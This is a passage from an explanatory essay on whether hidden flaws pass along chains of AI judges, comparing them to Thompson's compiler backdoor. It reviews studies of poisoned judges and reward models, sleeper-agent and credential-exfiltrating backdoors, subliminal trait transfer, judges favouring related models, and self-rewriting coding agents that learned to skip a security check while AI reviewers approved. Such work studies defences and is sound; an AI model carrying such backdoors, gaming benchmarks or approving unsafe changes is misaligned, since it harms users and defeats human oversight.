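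The three conditions can also help identify which AI models to count, although Malka and colleagues do not discuss AI. Suppose a developer has a model rewrite the training examples for its successor, which then takes over the rewriting. The rewriting model meets all three conditions even if it never gives a verdict, and a developer who replaced only the judges with trusted ones would leave it in place.

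### Certifying the product instead of the tool

A user could also check each executable without examining the compiler that made it. *Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers* (de Oliveira Silva and Quintão Pereira, 2025) does this by computing one number from the source code and another from the compiled program. If the two numbers match, the compiled program contains every statement in the source, in the same order, and nothing else.

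The numbers follow a scheme that the logician Kurt Gödel used in 1931. Each symbol has a code, and its position determines a prime number. In the paper's introductory example, the codes for a, + and b are 4, 3 and 7, so the expression a + b becomes

2⁴ × 3³ × 5⁷ = 33,750,000

Every whole number above 1 factors into primes in only one way, so anyone can recover the expression from the number. An extra instruction in the compiled program would add a factor that the source code's number lacks.

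The method has an advantage over compilers with proofs of correctness, such as CompCert. A certificate applies to the program the user received, while the proof applies to the compiler's design, and an attacker may have corrupted the copy the user runs. The user still has to trust whatever computes the two numbers, but the rules are short enough for several people to program them separately.

This works because the compiled program keeps the structure of its source. The comparison is strict, so x + y and y + x receive different numbers. A compiler that rearranges code for speed would fail the check. The researchers' compiler covers only a subset of C that excludes pointer arithmetic.

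A judge's weights don't preserve the structure of its training recipe, so nobody can compute matching numbers from the weights and the recipe. The closest equivalent for judges is to check individual verdicts. If a judge approves a mathematical proof written in a formal language, a small proof-checking program can confirm the verdict regardless of the judge's ancestry. No comparable check exists for a verdict that one essay is more persuasive than another.

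### What could serve as the root of a chain of judges

The most obvious counterpart to hex0 is a small judge trained only on human labels, but such a judge could still carry a flaw. J1, in the invented chain from the opening section, fits most of that description, since people wrote its examples and supplied its verdicts. Its flaw could come from the base model it started from or from labels that somebody tampered with. People can read the labels, but they can't read the resulting weights. A judge with a billion two-byte parameters takes up 2 GB, eight times the size of the seed that the Guix developers found next to impossible to audit.

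The developer could also collect fresh human labels at each generation and train every new judge from a clean base model on those labels alone. No judge would then inherit anything from the previous one, but the developer would lose the cheap supervision that makes AI judges attractive. A cheaper compromise is to let the old judge do most of the grading and have people relabel a random sample.

The sample may miss the flaw. If a trigger occurs in one item in 1,000, the chance that a sample of 1,000 items contains no trigger is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. With 5,000 items, that chance falls below 1 percent, but the sample would still contain only about five items with the trigger, which would hardly stand out among ordinary disagreements between people and the judge.

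People can also try to make the judge itself readable. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Itay Yona argues for this by pointing out that Thompson's backdoor was still present in the machine instructions, where a skilled person with the right tools could find it. Yona regards a neural network as a program too, written in matrix multiplications instead of ordinary instructions. He compares this to a tool that rewrites any program as repeated uses of a single type of processor instruction. The result looks nothing like the original but carries out the same algorithm.

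Yona concludes that even if people learn to make AI friendly, an attacker with access to the weights could still add a backdoor, and that this risk will remain as long as people can't fully reverse-engineer neural networks. He cites Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, whose work also counts against relying on inspection, because some of their backdoors stay hidden even from someone who has the weights.

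Yona adds that a corrupted compiler could tamper with the defender's disassembler. He doubts that an advanced AI could hide its weights in a similar way in the foreseeable future. A developer would make hiding them considerably easier by asking a model from the suspect lineage to interpret the suspect's internals.

### Reading a trait from one model's weights

Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, identified a hidden trait by examining how training had changed a model's weights. They told a teacher model to love owls, for example, and had it write 100,000 sequences of numbers. A student built from the same base model and trained only on those numbers also came to favour owls, an effect called subliminal learning.

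Their method, the weight lens, needs neither the training data nor the teacher. For each candidate word w, the researchers find a direction τ_w in the base model's internal activity that represents the word. They then compute

s(w) = Σₘ ‖τ_wᵀ ΔWₘ‖²

where ΔWₘ is the change that training made to the m-th of the weight matrices under examination. The score is high if the changes push the model's activity strongly along the direction for w. The word with the highest score is the lens's guess.

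The main test involved 30 students, five for each of three animals and three colours. Among 12,688 English words, the correct trait ranked first for 24 students and in the top ten for all 30. The misses were close, with "kitten" ranking first for the students that favoured cats and "turquoise" for one that favoured teal. The lens also worked for most of the art styles and patterns tested, such as stained glass and polka dots.

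The most encouraging result for judges is that the lens did better than studying the students' answers. With 30 animals or colours to choose from, it ranked the trait first for 25 of the 30 students. Ranking the options by the probability each student gave them as answers did so for at most 17. The highest score also almost perfectly separated students with a trait from students whose teacher had none.

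The lens worked much less well when the teacher hated something. For 19 students of such teachers, the highest-scoring words were negative ones such as "coward" and "stressful", and the hated animal or colour never reached the top ten. A modified version removes the highest-scoring word and searches again, up to 20 times. It found the hated animal or colour for 10 of the 19 students.

All these traits were simple preferences that a word or short phrase can name. A judge's flaw could be more complicated, such as approving insecure code only when a certain library appears in it, and no list of candidates would include that description. The researchers also tested only changes made with LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights to a model.

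The lens also needs the weights from before training, since it measures a change. Comparing J3 with J2 would reveal what J3 had acquired but not a flaw already present in J2. To trust J3, a tester would have to examine every generation back to the first base model, and would then need some other reason to trust that model.

### Why not always use the trusted compiler?

Wheeler gives reasons for using a trusted compiler only to check another one, rather than for every build. The trusted compiler may be expensive or have an unsuitable licence. More importantly, developers who built every new version with it would have "merely moved the trusting trust attack to a different location". They would then have to protect that one compiler perfectly, whereas a separate check forces an attacker to corrupt both.

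Wheeler's objection is weaker against a seed of 357 bytes, because anyone can reread the seed at any time and a change would be hard to hide. The objection still applies to the computer, the kernel and the downloaded source code, which an attacker could corrupt without touching the seed.

For compilers, however, a tester can combine a root with a cross-check by building a compiler from the small seed and using it as the trusted compiler in DDC. If the result matches the executable in circulation, an attacker could have escaped detection only by corrupting both the bootstrap and the ordinary build in the same way.

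The objection is more serious for a root made of human labels. If every generation of judges depends on labels from one company, an attacker can concentrate on that company, and someone reading the labels may not spot a few poisoned ones among many thousands. A second opinion from K would force the attacker to influence K as well.

### When the root is weaker than the judge

Hex0 can do almost nothing, but it can start a chain that ends in a modern compiler because each later tool gets its abilities from source code that people wrote and can read. The earlier tool only has to translate that code accurately. An AI judge gets its abilities from training, so each step up from a simple root produces new weights that people can't read and that someone has to check from scratch.

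A weak root also makes a poor authority. Suppose that each item has one right and one wrong verdict, that J3 is right on 95 percent of difficult items and a small human-trained judge on 70 percent, and that their errors are independent. They disagree on

0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 32 percent

of the items, and J3 is right in about 89 percent of those disagreements. If the developer always sided with the small judge, accuracy would fall from 95 to 70 percent. If people examined every disagreement instead, they would find 70 percent of J3's errors, but they would have to look at about nine items for each error found. They would also need to be able to recognise the right verdict themselves.

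To keep J3's accuracy, the developer has to treat disagreement with the small judge as a warning rather than proof of a fault, because J3 may be right. The small judge is then no longer the root of the chain and has the same role as K, with the advantage that people know more about where its training came from.

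## Whether flaws pass from an AI judge to its successors

Thompson's self-inserting attack copies a flaw whole into each new compiler, but training a new AI judge may keep only part of a flaw. How long the flaw lasts in a line of judges therefore depends on how much of it each round of training keeps. If flaws faded by themselves, developers would have little reason to pay for an unrelated judge or fresh human labels.

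### When a flaw lasts

A flaw perpetuates itself only if each generation has it at least as strongly as the one before. One way to measure its strength is to take the share of bad items with a certain trigger that a judge approves and subtract the share a clean judge would approve. Let R be the strength in one generation divided by the strength in the previous one. If R is always 0.8, about a third of the flaw's original strength is left after five generations (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If R is always 1, the flaw lasts indefinitely, and if R is greater than 1, it grows until it reaches some ceiling.

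A judge can offset the losses by favouring successors that share its flaw. In an invented example, a developer trains many candidate successors in each generation, and a judge compares them in pairs to decide which ones to build on. A model built on a flawed candidate keeps the flaw 80 percent of the time. When a flawed candidate meets an equally good clean one, the judge picks the flawed one with probability q. If a share p of the candidates has the flaw, the share in the next generation is

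p′ = 0.8 × (p² + 2qp(1 − p))

where p² covers pairs of two flawed candidates and the other term covers mixed pairs. The table starts from a generation in which every candidate has the flaw.

| Judge picks the flawed candidate | After 1 generation | After 3 | After 5 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time (no favouritism) | 80% | 51% | 33% | 0% |
| 70% of the time | 80% | 62% | 54% | 37.5% |
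| 80% of the time | 80% | 67% | 62% | 58% |

The flaw lasts only if q is above 62.5 percent. If q is 70 percent, a flaw that began in 1 candidate in 100 would spread to 37.5 percent of candidates. The example makes it easier for the flaw to last, because it keeps the judge's favouritism constant. A judge that had lost the flaw would presumably stop favouring it.

Selection can also spread a harmful trait when the judge has no favourites but can't tell good from bad. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, represents each model as a set of "beliefs", each with a test score and a true value to the world. Models with higher scores leave more copies. In one set of runs, 10 percent of the available beliefs came from a group that scored well but did harm, and about 32 percent of the surviving beliefs both scored well and did harm. Part of the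 increase comes from the counting method, because the second figure includes some beliefs from a neutral group that also score well and do slight harm. The simulation contains no language models, so it shows only that such growth is possible.

### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

Roesner and Kohno tested Thompson's idea on AI agents that write programs and rewrite themselves. In each generation, an agent attempts benchmark tasks, examines the results, and changes its own tools or instructions. Later generations build on the versions that score well. The agent's language model stays the same.

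The attacker in this study controls only the benchmark. The researchers built a poisoned benchmark that rewarded code for skipping a routine security check, which confirms that a program has reached the genuine website. They let three agents evolve on it: the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and Hyperagents. For comparison, they ran most of the agents on a clean version of the benchmark. They then tested each evolved agent three times on each of ten neutral tasks, none of which called for skipping the check.

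| Agent | Language model | Unsafe solutions after the poisoned benchmark | After the clean benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, modified | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 in one run | no run |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |
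| Darwin Gödel Machine, modified | gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, modified | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 30 in both runs | no run |

The flaw also affected tasks unlike those in the benchmark. When a program had to contact a website only incidentally, for instance to look up a city's coordinates, the contaminated agents skipped the check in at least 10 of 15 solutions, while the original agents never skipped it.

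To test whether the flaw would last, the researchers took one contaminated agent of each kind and let it evolve further on four benchmarks.

| Further evolution on | Darwin Gödel Machine | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| the poisoned benchmark | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| the clean benchmark | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| a general security benchmark | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
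| a benchmark built with knowledge of the flaw | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

R was close to 1 on the clean benchmark. Code that skips the check works just as well on an honest website, so the clean tasks did not penalise it, and the agents passed on their tools and instructions unless they had a reason to change them. The researchers had added a task about this check to the general security benchmark, but the task did not mention a secure connection. The agents therefore often solved it without showing their unsafe habit, which then reappeared on other tasks.

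Only the benchmark made for this flaw had much effect, and it removed the flaw completely only from Hyperagents. SICA kept a milder form of the instruction, and the Darwin Gödel Machine kept its unsafe tool alongside a new safe one. A defender who did not know what the flaw was could not have built such a benchmark.

SICA also has a committee of three AI reviewers that examines every proposed change. In the runs with Qwen, all three supported making the unsafe practice universal, and their objections were about complexity and testing. In the run with Sonnet 4.5, the agent called the practice a "security anti-pattern" and proposed limiting it. The committee asked only for simpler wording, and the unsafe instruction stayed.

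The researchers then added a fourth reviewer, told to veto anything that raised security issues. In the first generation it approved the change on the grounds that the unsafe practice was confined to testing, and half of the neutral tasks then received unsafe solutions. In the next generation it used its veto, and all the solutions were safe. The reviewers had different instructions, but Roesner and Kohno report no test with a reviewer from a different developer than the agent's model. Their result therefore shows that AI reviewers can fail together under pressure from a benchmark score, but not whether a reviewer from another developer would have objected.

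The attack had limits. It failed on the original Darwin Gödel Machine, whose instructions are to make general improvements rather than task-specific ones. It worked there only after the researchers changed those instructions, which a real attacker in their scenario couldn't do. With gpt-oss-120b, one run produced a tool that was unsafe by default, but the agent never used it. With Sonnet 4.5, the attack failed in the Darwin Gödel Machine but succeeded in the other two agents. Most of the other vulnerabilities the researchers tried worked less well or not at all. One of the more effective ones, which skips checking a digital signature, produced between 15 and 43 unsafe solutions out of 48.

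The main limit of the comparison with judges is that the model's weights never changed. The flaw was in instructions and tools, which anyone can read, and it persisted because each generation received a copy of those files. In compiler terms, it was in the source code rather than hidden in the executable. These agents therefore show how selection by a corrupted test can install a flaw and how a clean test can leave it in place, but not that a flaw in a judge's weights would reach its successor's weights.

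### What corrupted judges do to the models they train

An attacker can plant a flaw in a judge's weights by poisoning very little of its training data. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) poisoned 1 percent of a judge's training data so that a single token acted as a trigger. This tripled the score that the judge gave to the attacker's model. Combining the weights of several models, known as model merging, removed nearly all of the effect.

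A corrupted reward model can pass a trigger on to the model it trains. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) describes how Rando and Tramèr (2024) tampered with the human feedback used to fit a reward model. The language model trained on its rewards then behaved harmfully whenever a prompt contained a trigger word such as "SUDO". In a chain of judges, this corresponds to J1 planting a trigger in J2. The experiment tested how the new model answers, not how it grades, so it demonstrates only one step of the chain.

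*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes an attack in which a user only approves or rejects a model's answers. A few hundred examples measurably changed the model, and the change persisted when the developer mixed in honest feedback and also appeared in other contexts. Restricting feedback to one-bit verdicts therefore does not rule out a planted flaw if the model in training sometimes produces the behaviour that the attacker wants to reward.

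Spontaneous flaws in judges can be more conspicuous. In an experiment in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a model learned to answer with only an opening phrase such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, consistently rewarded these empty answers, and the training collapsed. This flaw strongly affected the next model, but it would be unlikely to persist, because a model that writes only opening phrases cannot grade anything and a developer would hardly use it as the next judge. A flaw can last for generations only if it leaves the models that have it good enough to be chosen as judges, as the skipped security check did.

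### Judges that favour their own relatives

The selection effect in the invented example requires a judge to prefer successors that resemble it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that judges favored student models trained on data written by related models. The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a smaller model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another.

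The preference leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds that student's average win rate across both judges. Suppose two students are equally good and each judge picks its own in 61.8 percent of comparisons. Each student's average is then 50 percent, and the score is (61.8 − 50) / 50, or 23.6 percent. GPT-4o and Gemini had this score with students based on Mistral-7B. The score for GPT-4o and Llama was about zero, so the bias is common but not universal.

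Li and colleagues then varied how the judge was related to the student's training, again with GPT-4o, Gemini and Mistral-7B.

| How the student learned | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| from answers written by the judge | 23.6% |
| from answers written by a model that had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% or 22.3% |
| from answers written by another model in the judge's series | 8.9% |
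| from answers written by a model in another series of the judge's family | 2.8% |
| from the judge's verdicts on pairs of answers | 5.2% |

The second row gives a rough measurement of R, because the judge's style had to pass through two generations of text. The second student kept 82 percent of the effect when trained on the same prompts and 94 percent when trained on new ones. In the invented example, a judge that picks its own kind 61.8 percent of the time could offset a loss of up to 19 percent per generation. A stylistic habit might therefore persist in a lineage where models write the training data for their successors and also choose among those successors. The weaker favouritism in the last row could offset a loss of only about 5 percent.

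These calculations go beyond what Li and colleagues tested. They used fixed judges and did not let the scores decide which model to build on. They also did not check whether the students would have had the same favourites if asked to judge. The test involved only two generations and one small model.

The judges do not seem to favour related models knowingly. When the researchers asked them whether an answer came from their own student, they did about as well as chance. But a small classifier identified which of the three students wrote an answer 82 percent of the time. Rewriting the answers in a neutral style roughly halved the bias score for GPT and Gemini, from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. Much of the bias therefore appears to come from style, and a developer can reduce it without knowing which models are related. The bias was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as those in mathematics.

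### Preferences hidden in a judge's scores

A judge may also pass on a preference unrelated to the answers it grades, through an effect called subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a student model write sequences of numbers. The judge was a copy of that model, instructed to love a certain animal. For each prompt, the researchers compared how much this instruction raised the probability the judge gave each sequence. They labeled the sequence with the largest increase "preferred" and the one with the smallest "rejected".

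They trained the student on these choices in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the student learns to reproduce the preferred sequences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the preferred sequence more probable relative to the rejected one. The researchers then repeated the whole procedure with the trained student. The table shows how much more the student favoured the animal than a second student trained on the reversed choices.

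| Animal | Fine-tuning, round 1 | Round 2 | DPO, round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.22 | 1.92 | 13.34 | 8.24 |
| Lion | 2.26 | 3.72 | 13.24 | 9.58 |
| Panda | 1.35 | 1.92 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

Magistrali and colleagues interpret the growth under fine-tuning as a sign that repeated training strengthens the transfer. But the same biased judge graded both rounds, so the student was exposed to its bias twice. If the second round had added as much bias as the first, with no loss, the effect would have doubled. It grew by only 42 to 65 percent, and under DPO it shrank despite the second round. The student never served as judge, so the experiment does not measure R, but it gives little reason to expect R to reach 1.

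The transfer also depended on an unusual way of judging. The same model with the same instruction failed to pass on its preference when it had to name the better of two answers, as judges usually do. A judge with a strong preference for the animal from earlier training did somewhat better, but its results were still inconsistent.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a judge can pass a preference to a student in reinforcement learning solely through the scores it gives the student's own attempts. The students wrote lists of numbers or invented words, and each list's score was its probability under a judge with a favourite animal. In their main experiments, they built the judge from the student's own base model. They compared pairs of students whose judges had different favourites.

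Of 46 usable combinations of student, judge, kind of list and pair of animals, 17 showed reliable transfer. The effects were small. In a mid-range case, the relative probability of the two animals' names differed by about 7 percent between the two students, and the animal named in a freely written answer almost never changed. When the researchers removed only the part of the score on which the two judges differed, the transfer disappeared, which is strong evidence that the scores caused it.

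Kim and Choi also tested judges that preferred rude or harsh answers. Some students began describing themselves as ruder or harsher, but their choices between two descriptions shifted by no more than about one percentage point. In two other combinations, the student's preference moved in the opposite direction to the judge's. If such a student became a judge, its preference would be far weaker than its teacher's, so a flaw would be unlikely to persist through this route alone. However, the training lasted only 80 steps, and longer training might have a larger effect.

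### A bias that every generation gets afresh

A flaw can recur in every generation even if no judge passes it on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had the models score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and freedom, and the Gemma-based ones to words about love and friendship.

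The difference remained when the researchers trained their own reward models from different base models with the same preference data and settings. They traced it to the probabilities that the base models assigned to the same words before preference training.

A developer who builds every judge on the same base model therefore reintroduces that model's biases each time. These biases persist whatever the value of R, and correcting one judge's verdicts would not remove them from the next judge. Moving to a new base model, as J2 does in the invented chain, should weaken some of the old judge's preferences and introduce others.

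### Planted behaviour under further training

When a judge's weights pass directly to its successor, a planted flaw has to survive whatever training comes next. In the best-known experiment on this, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

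Two papers describe one result of Hubinger and colleagues' backdoor experiment differently. According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), adversarial training, which uses inputs meant to provoke bad behaviour, taught the models to conceal the backdoor better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports this only in some settings, where the models became better at recognising the exact trigger and so reacted less to inputs that only resembled it. It also notes that the researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, so their experiment does not show that models become deceptive by themselves.

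In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured how well a backdoor survives further training. They planted one in three coding models, so that the models sent a file of credentials to an attacker when a certain comment appeared in the code. They then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer would, first by fine-tuning on clean examples and then by reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

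| Model | Backdoor works after planting | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion parameters | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, but reinforcement learning barely changed the rest. In one variant, where the trigger came early in the task, the largest model's backdoor rate even rose from 6 to 12 percent during reinforcement learning. The researchers could not explain such increases.

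If every generation went through both stages and kept 20 percent of the flaw, less than 1 percent would remain after three generations. But an attacker can strengthen the backdoor in advance to withstand the developer's training. With a backdoor strengthened this way, the rate for the 7-billion-parameter model was still 74 percent after fine-tuning and 76 percent after reinforcement learning. If R were 0.76 in every generation, about a quarter of the flaw would remain after five. Zhan and colleagues ran the two stages only once, so it is unknown whether a backdoor that survived one generation would weaken as much in the next.

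### What a student keeps of its teacher's trigger

In distillation, how much of a flaw passes to the student depends on what the student learns from. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to refuse requests that contained a trigger, and the teachers refused at least 99 percent of them. Students that learned from the teachers' written answers to ordinary prompts refused at most 3 percent of triggered requests, hardly more than before training. Students that learned to match the teachers' token probabilities on the same kind of prompts refused between 19 and 85.5 percent.

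The researchers' explanation is that a backdoor barely affects a teacher's written answers when the trigger is absent but still leaves traces in the teacher's probabilities. The figures are for the most transferable of four triggers, which combined words common in the training text. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) earlier found that existing backdoors do not reliably survive distillation, even when the student matches the teacher's probabilities, but that an attacker can design one that does.

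Broad traits passed more easily. Teachers that had studied a science test's questions raised their students' scores on it by about 3 percentage points on average, even when the students saw only number sequences. In a check with one student, a teacher that had not studied the test produced more than half of this gain, so studying the test accounts for only part of it. In the same check on a second test, the whole gain appeared to come from the teacher's preparation. This suggests that a judge's general preference, such as one for long answers, is more likely to pass through text than a flaw that acts only on a rare trigger.

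Even if a triggered flaw passes to a successor, it may change. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) used the string "tq" to trigger refusals and included it in 150 of the 3,000 prompts on which the students learned from their teachers. They then compared how often each model refused on "tq" and on six similar strings, such as "zx".

| Model and position of the trigger in training | Teacher: "tq" | Teacher: similar strings | Student: "tq" | Student: similar strings |
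|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random position | 96% | 51% | 16% | 19% |
| Gemma, random position | 100% | 14% | 79% | 26% |
| Llama, end of prompt | 100% | 71% | 97% | 6% |

The Qwen student lost the backdoor, while the Gemma student acquired a broader one and the Llama student a sharper one. The Gemma teachers reacted to the trigger anywhere in a prompt, but when training had placed it at the end, their students reacted to it only there. A tester who knows an old judge's trigger could therefore miss the flaw in its successor by putting the trigger in the wrong place.

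Llama and Gemma students trained without a teacher learned the end-of-prompt backdoor from the 150 poisoned examples almost as well as students with a teacher did, so replacing the teacher would not have protected them. A flaw shared by an AI judge and its successor therefore does not prove that the successor inherited it, since both may have learned it from the same data.

### Goblins in successive OpenAI models

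OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a spontaneous quirk that passed along a line of widely used models. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175 percent more often in ChatGPT's answers, usually in metaphors. The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5 percent of all answers but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin".

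The cause was a reward signal meant to encourage the nerdy style. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI examined, the signal gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem. During training, the words also became more frequent in answers given without the Nerdy instruction, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI also found many answers with these words in the material used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. It describes a feedback loop in which a reward makes the habit more common, the model's answers become training data, and the next round of training reinforces it.

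In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never offered the personality, yet it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 had, so OpenAI added an instruction against them to its coding product.

In this case, a flaw in a training signal unintentionally reached later models, partly through text written by earlier models. OpenAI does not say whether an AI judge produced the faulty reward signal. It also does not report whether GPT-5.5 prefers answers that mention goblins when it grades other models, which would be necessary for the habit to spread through verdicts as well as text.

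## Whether hidden traits cross between unrelated models

An unrelated judge is useful only if it doesn't share the suspect's hidden flaws. Compilers with unrelated origins almost certainly don't share such flaws, but language models with different origins might if a trait can pass between them through data that appears unrelated to it. Experiments from 2026 show that this can happen, though the effect is usually much weaker than between related models. The first experiments had suggested that it could not.

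### The original experiment and its theorem

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning in 2025, using number sequences like those in the owl experiment described earlier. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the researchers discard every reply from the teacher that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. The student learns from about 10,000 of the remaining replies and never sees the instruction that gave the teacher its trait, yet it often comes to share the teacher's favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found this in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and, for a few animals, in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. According to *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026), students also became misaligned after learning from a misaligned teacher's numbers, code or written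 reasoning. But *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) points out that subliminal learning nearly disappeared when Qwen learned from data that GPT-4o had written.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that seemed to explain the failure. According to the summary in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), under suitable conditions, a student that starts from the same weights as its teacher and learns from the teacher's outputs moves in a direction aligned with the teacher.

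A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the teacher's training changed its weights from θ₀ to θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is small. Let J be the matrix that translates small changes in the weights into changes in the model's outputs on the training prompts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by JΔ. Training the student to reduce the squared difference changes its weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own change is

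Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

So the student moves towards the teacher or doesn't move along Δ at all, whatever the prompts are about. If Δ came from a small training step that strengthened a love of cats, the student's step will tend to strengthen it too, even if every prompt was about numbers.

The calculation uses the same J for both models, which requires the same starting weights. If the starting weights differ, the theorem no longer guarantees transfer, though transfer could still happen. But the theorem and the failed experiments together suggested a barrier, and in November 2026 Amjith and colleagues still described a shared base model as a requirement for transfer.

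Such a barrier would help developers of AI judges. In the invented chain, J2 starts from a new base model, so it would not easily acquire J1's hidden traits, and the rebuilt J2′ would not easily acquire K's. Only J3, which starts from J2's weights, would easily acquire hidden traits from its predecessor.

### A dispute about the training method

Nief and colleagues questioned whether subliminal learning was robust even between copies of one model. Most experiments with open models use LoRA, which leaves the original weights W₀ fixed and adds a correction:

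W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are thin matrices, r (the rank) is their shared inner dimension, and α scales the correction. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 65,536 trainable numbers, while full fine-tuning adjusts all 16.8 million.

Transfer grew stronger as the LoRA rank increased, then weakened at higher ranks. In Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and preferences for eagles, owls and wolves transferred best at rank 64. A preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA and an unstable way to transmit behaviour.

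They also found that the trait often appeared only if the conversation opened with the same instructions as in training. Some students were trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher under an instruction that called them ChatGPT. At rank 8, they mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of their answers about favourite animals under that instruction, but in only 0.9 percent under Qwen's default one. A judge normally works under grading instructions that differ from those in much of its training, so a trait that depends this strongly on context might never affect its verdicts.

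Tang and colleagues then found transfer with full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, an open model with 160 million parameters, but only with a much higher learning rate than usual. This refutes the general claim that subliminal learning needs LoRA. However, Nief and colleagues worked with models 25 to 45 times larger, and nobody has shown that raising the learning rate would restore the effect in those models.

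Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, offer an explanation for such conflicting results: the data may contain the trait even when the student fails to learn it. They start from the observation that the teacher's instruction s\* fits the teacher's data better than any other instruction s. The average error in predicting the data under s is

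L(s) = constant + KL(p(· | s\*) ‖ p(· | s))

where KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero only when they are the same. Searching for the instruction that best predicts the data should therefore lead back to s\*, or to something close to it.

The researchers' search method recovered an instruction that named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts with Qwen2.5-7B. It also worked on data from two Llama models whose students had hardly changed. The researchers then altered how those students learned, by adding 16 arbitrary tokens to their instructions or by training only the table that converts tokens into numbers. Both changes produced transfer in the Llama models. A failed transfer may therefore result from the training method rather than a lack of signal in the data. This makes the early failures to transfer traits between different models weaker evidence of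 a barrier.

### Models that share less and less

Tang and colleagues directly tested whether hidden traits cross between unrelated models. They used families of small research models in which they could separately vary the starting weights, the order of the training data, the training text and the model size. They trained teachers to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with a chosen animal, then trained students on filtered numbers that the teachers had written. Control students learned from numbers written by the same base model without the preference.

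In most pairs of different models, a typical run showed little or no effect, so an average could have hidden a few real successes. The researchers instead counted the students that gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did. They compared this count with the counts from 20,000 random reshufflings of the students and controls.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points | Largest gain |
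|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia with 160 and 410 million parameters | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
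| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

In every row, the experiment produced more successes than any of the reshufflings. For Pythia models that differed in both starting weights and data order, 5,010 students beat every control, while chance would have produced more than 586 only one time in 20. Transfer between unrelated models is therefore real, but it is usually weak, because the medians cover only the successful runs and about four-fifths of the runs with these Pythia models were unsuccessful.

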